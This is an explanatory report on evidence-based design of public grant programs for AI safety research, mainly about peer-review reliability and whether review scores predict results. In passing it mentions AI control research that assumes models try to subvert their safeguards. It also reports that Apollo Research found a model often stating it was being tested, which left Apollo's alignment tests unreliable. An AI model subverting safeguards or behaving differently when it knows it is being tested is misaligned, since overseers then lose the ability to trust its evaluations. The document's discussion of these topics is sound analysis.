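# Evidence-based design of public funding programs for AI safety research

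## The decisions a public funder makes, and why AI safety research is hard to judge

A public funder of AI safety research is a government body that gives grants from tax money for work on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm, and that must account for its choices. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and Canada, among others, already give such grants. In evidence-based design, a funder bases the rules of its grant program on research about grant-making. Economists, sociologists and statisticians have studied grant-making for decades, mostly in biomedicine, where funders are large and keep long records. AI safety is a smaller and younger field whose researchers disagree about some basic matters, so a funder has to ask whether each biomedical finding would hold there too.

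### What AI safety researchers do

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Much of the technical work is in model evaluation, interpretability and scalable oversight. In model evaluation, researchers measure what a system can do, for instance whether a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical. In interpretability, they study the computations inside a model to explain how it turns an input into an output, since a model's behaviour alone might not reveal deception. In scalable oversight, they look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In one proposal, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and a person who could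 not have checked the answer directly judges which side won.

AI safety research also covers much more than the internal workings of models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and the screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA. A single call for proposals could draw applications on both topics, but few reviewers could judge both.

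Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus on what makes a topic AI safety research. Work on algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy meets their definition, yet many safety researchers treat it as marginal. A funder has to choose a definition because its call for proposals must state who may apply.

### From call to report

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) follows the usual course for a public grant. It announces a funding opportunity, researchers submit proposals, and staff check that these meet the formal requirements. A program officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on the staff, then usually sends each proposal to outside experts, who review it individually, as a panel, or both. Applicants can suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, according to NSF's *Merit Review Process*. Reviewers judge proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts,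 but they only advise. The program officer recommends an award or a refusal to a division director, who makes the next decision. A grants office then examines the business and financial side and can still turn down a proposal that the scientists favoured.

NSF allots 90 days to writing the proposal, six months to review and recommendation, and 30 days to the grants office, for a total of about ten months from call to award. The money then normally goes to the researcher's institution, and the researcher files regular progress reports and a final report.

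Private funders can be quicker. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word note. The foundation aimed to answer within two weeks, invite strong candidates to submit a full plan, and decide within about two months of the application, though payment was still conditional on legal checks. It also listed 21 research areas, marked its favourites, and admitted that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". A private foundation can admit this and proceed, but a public funder would have to explain to rejected applicants, and perhaps to auditors, why its staff's familiarity with an area should influence how it spends tax money.

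The two processes differ on nearly every choice that a funder can make about a program. Research on grant-making bears on six of them.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Who chooses | A panel of outside experts; a program manager on the staff; an outside expert to whom the funder hands a budget (a regrantor); the applicants themselves |
| By what rule | Highest average score; one reviewer's strong support; a manager's judgement; a partial lottery, which is a random draw among proposals that reviewers have already judged good enough to fund |
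| How fast | A decision within days or a few weeks on a short form; a decision after most of a year on a long one |
| For how long | Project funding, which pays for a specified plan with a budget and timetable; people funding, which gives a researcher long and flexible support without a fixed plan |
| With what conditions | Limits on topics and spending; reports; duties to publish results or share tools |
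| What counts as success | Papers and citations; methods that AI developers adopt; new researchers in the field; additionality, meaning research that would not have happened without the grant |

These choices constrain one another. A funder that wants to make a decision within two weeks will struggle to convene a panel, and one that funds a researcher for seven years without requiring a plan cannot judge the result against milestones.

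### Neglected, high-uncertainty and pre-paradigmatic

Advocates of public money for AI safety often run three descriptions of the field together. They mean different things and call for different remedies.

A neglected field receives little money and talent relative to its importance, so more of either could matter a lot. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, an account by the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences of its own program, explains the neglect with the standard economic argument that companies have weaker incentives to pay for foundational safety science than for better products, because the benefits spread to everyone and may arrive late. The neglect is uneven, though. Arb Research's review of technical AI safety in 2025 estimated that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on iterative alignment (adjusting a trained model's outputs towards what its developers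 want), nearly all of them employed by companies. A public grant there adds little to what companies already do, so the case for one is stronger in areas that no company needs for its next release.

A high-uncertainty field is one in which nobody can forecast well which projects will succeed. The problem may still be clear. For example, mathematicians working on a famous conjecture do not know whether they will prove it, but they would all recognise a proof. Funders usually respond to this uncertainty by supporting many attempts and accepting that most will fail.

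"Pre-paradigmatic" comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's narrower sense, a paradigm is a piece of science that a whole community takes as its model, such as Newton's *Principia*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives researchers new puzzles, ways to solve them, and a standard for judging the solutions. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools use different procedures and theories, and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. A pre-paradigmatic field is therefore one whose researchers do not yet agree on the main problems, methods or standards of success. The lack of an agreed standard is the biggest problem for a funder, because peer review depends on experts applying one.

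Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* reports that people often describe AI alignment in general as pre-paradigmatic, along with the group's own specialty, agent foundations. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it is for a system to have goals and act on them. Dovetail adds a qualification that matters for grant-making. Researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm, but they lack agreed concepts and methods for solving them.

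The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey rejects the label "pre-paradigmatic" for mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey argues that this branch inherited from computational neuroscience almost everything a paradigm provides. Its researchers assume, as neuroscientists do, that networks represent things and spread those representations over many neurons. They disable parts of a network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain. Both fields also count the same sort of result as a contribution, such as finding a neuron that responds to one particular celebrity. But Sharkey concedes that the branch could validly count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as part of machine learning. Sharkey also thinks that its current approach has entered a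 crisis, in Kuhn's sense, partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the basic unit that its researchers look for.

For a funder, the concession undermines most of the claim, because a field in crisis has shared methods but its experts have begun to doubt what those methods show. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) finds that interpretability has no signal of success comparable to that of applied machine learning, where a new method must beat its rivals on established benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers score different interpretability methods on incompatible metrics and often omit comparisons with simple alternatives. It proposes a common framework with five dimensions, which would help reviewers if the field adopted it.

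The work that best fits the label "pre-paradigmatic" has also become a smaller part of the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts notable events in the field's history. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of them in 2005–2013 and 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The exact shares deserve little weight because they depend on a judgment about what counts as an event, but the direction is hard to doubt. Most proposals that a funder receives today will probably describe experiments on real models, using methods that reviewers know. "Partly pre-paradigmatic" seems the fairest description of the field, because researchers increasingly share methods but have made less progress towards agreeing on what a good result would prove.

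### Doubt about the outcome and disagreement about the goal

Reviewers of AI safety proposals may disagree about what counts as success. For example, they may all expect that training a language model further on human ratings would make it refuse harmful requests more reliably, but disagree about whether this would make AI safer. When a team proposes to test a drug for heart failure, nobody knows whether the drug will work, but every reviewer would count fewer deaths as success.

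Arb Research's review shows where such disagreement comes from by setting out the assumptions behind each line of work. The case for iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Research on AI control instead supposes that advanced systems already have the wrong aims and are trying to subvert their safeguards, and looks for ways to get useful work out of them regardless. A reviewer who worries about this could expect the training project to reach every milestone and still give it a lower score.

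A small model makes the consequence plain. Let the score that reviewer *i*, who belongs to school *k*, gives to proposal *j* be

score = *q*<sub>j</sub> + *d*<sub>kj</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

where *q* is the part of the proposal's value on which all schools agree, *d* is the amount by which one school rates it above or below that, and *e* is the individual reviewer's error. If *d* is zero, more reviewers help in a predictable way: when their errors are independent, four times as many reviewers halve the typical error of the average. No number of reviewers removes *d*. A panel drawn from one school only measures that school's opinion more precisely. On a mixed panel the result depends on the seats. If one school rates a proposal two points too high and another rates it two points too low, a panel of three from the first school and one from the second adds a point to the average, and the reverse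 panel takes a point away. The funder has shaped the outcome when it sends the invitations.

Biomedical reviewers also belong to different schools, and a cell biologist and a clinician may want different things from the same budget. But they are much less divided than AI safety reviewers, because medicine has outcomes, such as survival, that nearly everyone accepts.

The extent of disagreement in AI safety is not well measured. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 research areas for importance and for tractability, defined as whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Of the 53 who answered, 52 rated at least one area highly on both counts, but they could each have favoured a different area. The survey mainly invited researchers who had written key papers in each area and encouraged them to rate only what they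 knew, so the result may show little more than specialists' confidence in their own fields. About one in ten of the 515 people invited took part, and the top-ranked area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect importance score from three people.

Bengio and colleagues report "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They developed their text through rounds of feedback meant to bring out points of broad consensus, a procedure that tends to leave out disputes. Experts can also agree that a problem deserves money without agreeing on what would count as solving it. Bengio and colleagues call AI evaluation an immature field, in which developers improve on, game and exhaust each new benchmark. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that it is often uncertain how well current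 measures prevent harm.

Safety tests can also become outdated while a grant is running. Bengio and colleagues describe how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6, an Anthropic model, often generated text stating that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. A team funded a year or two earlier to build such a test could have done everything it promised and still produced one that no longer measured what the funder wanted to know.

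### Kinds of evidence, and whether they transfer

The list below ranks the main kinds of studies of grant-making by how firmly they can establish that a rule or a grant caused a result, from strongest to weakest.

1. A randomised trial assigns grants or procedures by chance, so it can show their average effect on the applicants in the trial, but it cannot show that other applicants or another field would respond alike.
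2. A regression discontinuity compares applicants just above and just below the funding line, the score above which proposals get money. It can show what a grant did for borderline cases, and cannot show what it did for the best ones.
3. A matched comparison pairs grantees with similar researchers who got no grant. It can cover a whole program, but it cannot rule out that the funder saw some promise in the grantees that the data do not record.
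4. A survey of grantees can show how they spent the money and what they think they would have done without it. It cannot show that they are right, and they have reason to please the funder.
5. A formal model can show what follows from stated assumptions about reviewers and applicants. It cannot show that the assumptions are true.

This order ranks results by how much to trust them in the setting where they were obtained. The order can reverse when a funder applies the results elsewhere. For example, an AI safety funder may learn less from an excellent trial among cancer researchers than from a simple survey of AI safety researchers.

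Whether a finding from another field applies to AI safety depends largely on what the study measured. The hours applicants spend on a long form and the time to a decision mean the same thing in any field, so findings about them should carry over well, though a ten-month wait does more harm where a test can lose its value within a year. Findings about whether reviewers pick the best proposals carry over less reliably, because they depend on a later measure of which proposals were best. Biomedical studies commonly use papers, citations and patents. Their results apply to AI safety only as far as those counts track real progress there, and the rival schools do not agree on what real progress would be.

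## Whether reviewers agree about the same proposal

Researchers can study agreement between reviewers without knowing which proposals were best, so they can do it even though AI safety has no agreed measure of progress. They only need two or more people to score the same proposal independently. If the scores differ widely, an applicant's chances depend on which reviewers the funder happened to invite.

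Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with single-rater reliability, the share of the variation in individual reviewers' scores that reflects differences between proposals. It is 1 when all reviewers give each proposal the same score and 0 when one reviewer's scores carry no information about another's. Reviewers can share a mistake, so high reliability does not show that their scores are right or that they predict results. But if another reviewer would probably score the same proposal very differently, a single reviewer's score cannot predict results well.

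### How much averaging helps

Take, for each proposal, the average score it would get from all eligible reviewers. Let *V*<sub>p</sub> be the variance of those averages across proposals, and *V*<sub>e</sub> the variance of individual reviewers' scores around them. Single-rater reliability is then

*r* = *V*<sub>p</sub> / (*V*<sub>p</sub> + *V*<sub>e</sub>)

Averaging *k* independent reviewers divides the error variance by *k* and leaves the differences between proposals alone. The reliability of the average is therefore

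*r*<sub>k</sub> = *V*<sub>p</sub> / (*V*<sub>p</sub> + *V*<sub>e</sub>/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

which statisticians call the Spearman-Brown formula. Suppose one reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, so that the error variance is four times the variance between proposals. Three reviewers give 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. Six give 0.60, and it takes sixteen to reach 0.80.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, use 0.75 as the conventional threshold for "good" reliability. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.2, reaching that threshold takes twelve reviewers per proposal, so a call that attracts 200 proposals would need 2,400 reviews. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people to their survey of AI safety researchers. Each of them would have to write between four and five reviews for this one call, and many of them would be applicants.

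The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent errors. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, studied correlated errors in panels of up to eight language models from different developers, which reviewed 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Human reviewers who trained in the same few groups could also share errors, though to a lesser degree. The formula would not reveal this, since it counts shared errors as agreement about the proposal.

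### What funders' records show

The most direct test is to have a second set of reviewers assess the same proposals. Cole, Cole and Simon did this in 1981 with proposals to NSF. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among the studies showing that the outcome of a grant application depends on which reviewers are assigned to it.

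Repeating a review is expensive, so most later researchers have used funders' records, which often hold several independent scores for each application. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2003) analysed about 10,000 ratings from the Australian Research Council, which funds research across disciplines. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), two committee members scored each application before the committee met, and those scores are available for 2012 to 2014. The last column below shows the result of applying the Spearman-Brown formula to each figure.

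| Funder | Applications analysed | One reviewer | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council, science | 1,644 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Australian Research Council, social science and humanities | 687 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 |
| CIHR | 11,624 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Most of these figures are low, and they come from different countries, disciplines and decades. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders, which had three to five reviewers per application, would need 8 to 14 to reach 0.75. The Canadian figure is the outlier, perhaps partly because of the mix of applications. Both reviewers placed about a fifth of them below the minimum fundable score, and a pool with many weak proposals is easier to sort.

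Even in Canada, disagreement between reviewers hurt an application's chances. After adjustment for the applicant's record and other factors, applications whose two reviewers were within a point of each other received final scores 0.23 higher than those whose reviewers were further apart. Funded and unfunded applications often differed by less than 0.1 on a scale that ran to 4.9, so a proposal can miss out on funding solely because it divides reviewers. A field with rival schools of thought will produce more such proposals.

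Most of the disagreement in the Norwegian records came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variance in disagreement. A funder that adjusted scores to remove every reviewer's habitual strictness or leniency would have cut the disagreement by about 1.5%.

### A zero among the best proposals

The most discouraging result comes from a 2018 experiment that replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research. The experimenters had 43 reviewers score and critique 25 NIH applications, and found no agreement on the applications' quality in either the scores or the written comments. Reviewers did not agree either on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. If single-rater reliability were zero, adding reviewers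 would not help, because the Spearman-Brown formula gives zero reliability for a panel of any size.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, reply that the experiment could easily have produced a zero even if NIH reviewers can tell good proposals from bad. As the experimenters pointed out, it included only strong applications, all of which NIH eventually funded. Studying only a narrow band of cases weakens a correlation, a problem called range restriction. Reviewers' errors stay the same size, but the proposals differ less, so *V*<sub>p</sub> shrinks and reliability falls.

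For example, suppose single-rater reliability over all applicants is 0.4 and the proposals' underlying scores follow a bell curve. The underlying scores of the top fifth then have only about 22% of the full pool's variance, so reliability among those proposals is about 0.13. Such a low reliability is hard to estimate. A statistician has to subtract the spread that reviewers' errors alone would produce from the spread between the proposals' average scores. In a small sample, chance can easily leave nothing after the subtraction, and the estimate is then exactly zero.

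Erosheva and colleagues showed this with 72 applications to a biomedical program, each scored by three reviewers without discussion. Across all the applications, single-rater reliability was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, the estimates dropped, in several cases to zero. This probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because they picked the top applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. That narrows the spread of those scores more than selection by an earlier panel would.

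Two of the Norwegian funders illustrate the same point without any selection by researchers. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam typically scored an application within about half a point of its average on a seven-point scale, while those at the Kavli Trust scored within about one point. Yet single-rater reliability was lower at Dam (0.18 against 0.26) because its scores were less spread out than Kavli's. Kavli had only twelve reviewers, so its figures are less certain. Even so, a funder may be mistaken to treat low reliability as proof of careless reviewing.

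The reply refutes the broad reading of the NIH experiment, that reviewers cannot tell good proposals from bad. It does not show that they can rank the good ones, and Erosheva and colleagues do not claim that it does. They argue that scores from reviewers asked to rate the whole pool cannot settle that question, and suggest asking reviewers separately to compare only the top proposals. The reply weakens the finding of zero agreement more than the finding about strengths and weaknesses, since a narrow range of quality does not obviously explain why reviewers use the scale so differently.

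Other evidence suggests that reviewers agree least about the top-scoring proposals, where funders most need agreement. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, set a hypothetical funding line and checked whether pairs of reviewers placed each application on the same side of it. Pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the fundable range of scores was much narrower, so a second reviewer's score was more likely to fall outside it. Still, a funder that can support one proposal in ten makes its hardest choices within that range. Some funders have responded by drawing lots among the proposals that reviewers judge fundable.

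### Two committees for the same machine learning paper

The closest evidence from AI comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. Its organisers have twice sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. These were finished papers rather than proposals, but a paper's value, like a proposal's, is partly a matter of opinion, and many AI safety researchers publish at such conferences.

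Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, and each accepted only about half of the papers the other had accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. About half of the accepted papers would again have been different if the other committee had made the decisions.

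The committees agreed less about the top papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but they had only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. Grant programs often accept a smaller share of applications than NeurIPS does, so this is a real concern for them too.

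These figures describe whole committees. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, applies the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to the correlation between the 2021 committees' average scores (0.586) and gets a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three. Machine learning reviewers therefore agree about as much as grant reviewers do. Agreement among journal reviewers is similar, averaging 0.34 in a meta-analysis of 48 studies cited in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014).

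When the 2021 organisers showed area chairs (who lead the review of each paper) what the other committee had written, 48% of responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Reviewers also often gave different scores because they had noticed different things. Liu and colleagues broke the reviews into separate points and found that the second committee had raised only about a third of the first committee's points, and that 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer.

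According to Huang, nobody has repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021, but newer estimates exist for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a statistical model to the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. The estimated correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for the 2027 conference, while the number of papers grew eightfold.

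Until at least 2025, reviewers' scores for a single paper varied about as much as before, but fewer papers stood out and more clustered near the acceptance line. The reason is unclear from the ratings. The new submissions may have been mostly middling, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give high scores. If the submissions were mostly middling, a public funder whose call suddenly becomes popular could see the same decline without any change in its reviewers.

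How a funder collects scores can matter more than a small change in how well its reviewers agree. Between the 2026 and 2027 conferences, ICLR moved from six score levels to four, and the average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1. In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points between those two years. The coarser scale and fewer reviews accounted for 4.7 of these points, and greater disagreement among reviewers accounted for 0.7. With three reviewers and four levels, about a fifth of all papers tied at the acceptance line.

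### What discussion and training change

Many funders rely on panel meetings to resolve disagreements. Members explain their reasons and correct one another's misreadings, and their scores usually move closer together. Discussion has a smaller effect on funding decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, summarise earlier studies in which discussion reduced disagreement among panel members but did not make the final score more reliable.

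These findings are compatible because each panel converges on its own answer. Members of a panel all hear the same arguments for and against a proposal, while a second panel hears different ones. Members also work out together what a given score means, for instance by telling a colleague that a comment is harsher than the score that goes with it. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) call this "score calibration talk" and link it to how much scores vary both within and between panels. Sometimes the rules force convergence. At CIHR, the two assigned reviewers agreed on a consensus score after the discussion, and every other member then had to score within half a point of it.

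At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before the authors' replies and the discussion to 0.33 afterwards. At NeurIPS 2021, however, the correlation between separate committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586.

Convergence may even make decisions worse. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the ICLR score changes as if reviewers had only adjusted to one another and learned nothing new about the papers. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61% to 58%. The simulation shows that more agreement doesn't prove better decisions, but it doesn't measure the harm in real discussions, which do bring new information. A funder that wants to know how reliable its reviewers are has to keep the scores they gave before the meeting.

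There is little evidence that training makes reviewers agree more about real proposals. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 75 professors of public health in which a short video on the NIH rating scale made scores more accurate and more consistent, even among experienced reviewers. But the experiment tested whether the professors understood the scale, because they scored short summary descriptions that had a correct value on it. Real proposals have no such value. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, which found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training for grants and journals together and no clear evidence that any method works. They also cite a Norwegian funder where single-rater reliability was still 0.29 after an attempt to raise it.

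Pointing reviewers to the same issues may help more than explaining the scale. Liu and colleagues used a language model to build a checklist from past NeurIPS criticisms that anyone can verify against the paper. In a trial with 20 people, the checklist roughly halved the error in their rankings of papers, measured against the conference's ranking. The trial was small, and a checklist can draw reviewers' attention away from whatever it omits. In AI safety, someone would also have to decide which school of thought's criticisms to include.

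### Why disputed standards should lower agreement further

None of this work gives a figure for the reliability of AI safety grant reviewers, so the following is an inference. Biomedical and machine learning reviewers disagree this much even though they largely agree on what a good result would be. AI safety reviewers often do not agree on that, which should add another source of disagreement.

The size of the effect depends on which reviewers are assigned to which proposals. Suppose again that individual error has four times the variance of the quality on which everyone agrees, which gives a reliability of 0.2. Suppose also that the reviewers belong to two equal schools with opposite leanings, and that those leanings add as much variance as the shared quality does. Scores from two reviewers in the same school will then correlate at 2/6, or 0.33, and scores from reviewers in opposite schools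 will correlate at zero. The average across random pairs is 1/6, or 0.17, only slightly below the original 0.2. A funder that looked only at this average might conclude that the schools hardly matter, even though the choice of one reviewer could decide the outcome of a contested proposal.

Some indirect evidence supports the inference. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, varied the risks and strengths described in mock reviews and found that risks influenced scores more than strengths did, and that reviewers differed in how they evaluated the risks. AI safety proposals contain a lot of risk for reviewers to evaluate. In Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, the opposite of what they had predicted. They suggest that experts may see more of the issues on which informed people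 differ, though the experts may also have received the hardest applications.

Comparisons between disciplines offer less support for the idea that disputed standards greatly reduce agreement, because the evidence that reviewers agree less in the humanities is mixed. In Norway, disagreement was highest in the humanities, but it exceeded disagreement in mathematics and the natural sciences by only about 13% of the average. A study of the Austrian Science Fund, which Hesselberg and colleagues cite, found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. In Australia, reliability was 0.21 in social science and humanities and 0.19 in science. One possible explanation is that reviewers on a panel in a divided discipline tend to come from the same school of thought, which would raise their measured agreement. An AI safety funder whose reviewers agreed closely would need to check whether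 they had all come from the same few research groups.

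## Whether review scores predict results, and how panels treat novel ideas

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so a funder also needs to know the predictive validity of their scores (how well the scores predict the research's later results).

The correlation between a review score and any later result cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, as long as reviewers' errors are unrelated to the results. The average of three reviewers' scores typically has a reliability of 0.43, so its correlation with results can be at most 0.65.

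### What NIH scores predicted

In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test of whether review scores predict results. It covers 137,215 R01s, NIH's standard research project grants, awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH converts a review committee's score to a percentile, with 0 the best, and these funded grants averaged 14. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had by 2013, and the patents that cited the grant or its papers.

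Applicants with strong records tend to get good scores and do good research, so a simple correlation would overstate how much reviewers add to what the applicant's CV already shows. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, degrees, experience, previous NIH grants, institution, gender and ethnicity. With these controls, a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, predicted 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. Controlling for the applicant's background reduced the citation figure only from 20% to 15%.

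Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed only the 102,740 grants in the same data with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% received no citations.

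Both results can hold, as the figures from Fang and colleagues show. In their sample, each percentile point worse went with about 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-point difference therefore went with about 96 fewer citations, a third of what the average grant in the full data earned. But individual grants varied around that trend with a standard deviation of about 600 citations. Scores within the top 20 percentiles have a standard deviation of about 5.6, so the correlation is roughly 9.6 × 5.6 / 600, or 0.09, which means that scores explain just under 1% of the variation in citations. A funder therefore gains a lot from following the scores across thousands of grants, but almost nothing when choosing between two good proposals.

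Fang and colleagues go further and conclude that scores between 3 and 20 do not predict citations at all, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compared average citations at neighbouring scores. With about 5,000 grants per score, chance alone would typically move the gap between two neighbours by about 12 citations, more than the 9.6 they were looking for. They also point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, which could link scores to citations even if reviewers had no skill. This is a fair objection to the raw trend, but it does not apply to Li and Agha's comparisons within a single year.

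With scatter this wide, a funder would need about 320 grants in each of two groups to distinguish a ten-point difference in scores from chance. An AI safety program with a few dozen grants therefore could not use citations to tell whether its reviewers can predict results, even if everyone accepted citations as the measure.

### Beyond the funding line

Neither analysis includes rejected proposals. Li and Agha excluded them because a grant itself raises a researcher's output, so comparing funded with unfunded applicants would confuse the effect of the money with the skill of the reviewers. This exclusion restricts the range of scores and leaves no evidence about applicants whom a biased panel would have unfairly rejected.

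Li and Agha think it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential proposals, because better scores were associated with better research across nearly all of the funded range. Their conclusion extrapolates from funded proposals to rejected ones. If a committee marked down every unconventional proposal by 30 percentile points, hardly any of them would be funded, but scores could still predict citations among the funded conventional proposals as well as they do in the NIH data.

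Extra money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act briefly allowed NIH's heart, lung and blood institute to fund 165 grants that missed its usual cut-off, alongside 458 that met it. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. The comparison is limited because the grants below the cut-off were shorter and smaller, and there were so few of them that it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

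The other study comes from machine learning, where researchers usually post or publish their rejected papers elsewhere, so the papers can still earn citations. Wang studied 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. For each year, Wang ranked the rejected papers by average review score and selected enough of the top-ranked ones to enlarge the conference by 10%. These papers ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in that year's citations than a random draw of rejected papers. For a 1% enlargement, the difference was 10.7 points. Review scores in an AI field therefore help predict citations even among rejected papers. However, the reviewers were judging finished papers, which are presumably easier to judge than research plans, and Wang could trace citations for only 70% of the rejected papers.

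### Do novel proposals score lower?

Critics of peer review often call panels conservative. They are right only if novel proposals score lower, the lower scores are undeserved, and the loss is serious because a few exceptional projects produce most of the value of research. People who accept one of these claims often assume the other two, but the evidence for each is quite different.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how reviewers score novelty, run within a real competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned, anonymized proposals from a pool of 150 short proposals. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the experimenters measured its novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had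 never appeared together in about 21 million published articles.

The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale, and the most novel fifth accounted for this gap. Among the less novel proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher.

People often overstate this result by citing it as experimental proof of bias. The experimenters could assign reviewers at random, but not novelty. To isolate the effect of novelty, they had to control for topic, length, the applicant's record and other features, which they could do for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without controls, the penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The controls may well be appropriate, but the size of the penalty depends on them and not on the random assignment.

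The random assignment does support the other main finding, that reviewers give lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The gap between the nearest and the most distant reviewers was about a point. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more flaws. If an AI safety funder sent interpretability proposals to interpretability specialists but had only generalists to review its societal resilience proposals, the resilience proposals would probably get an unearned advantage.

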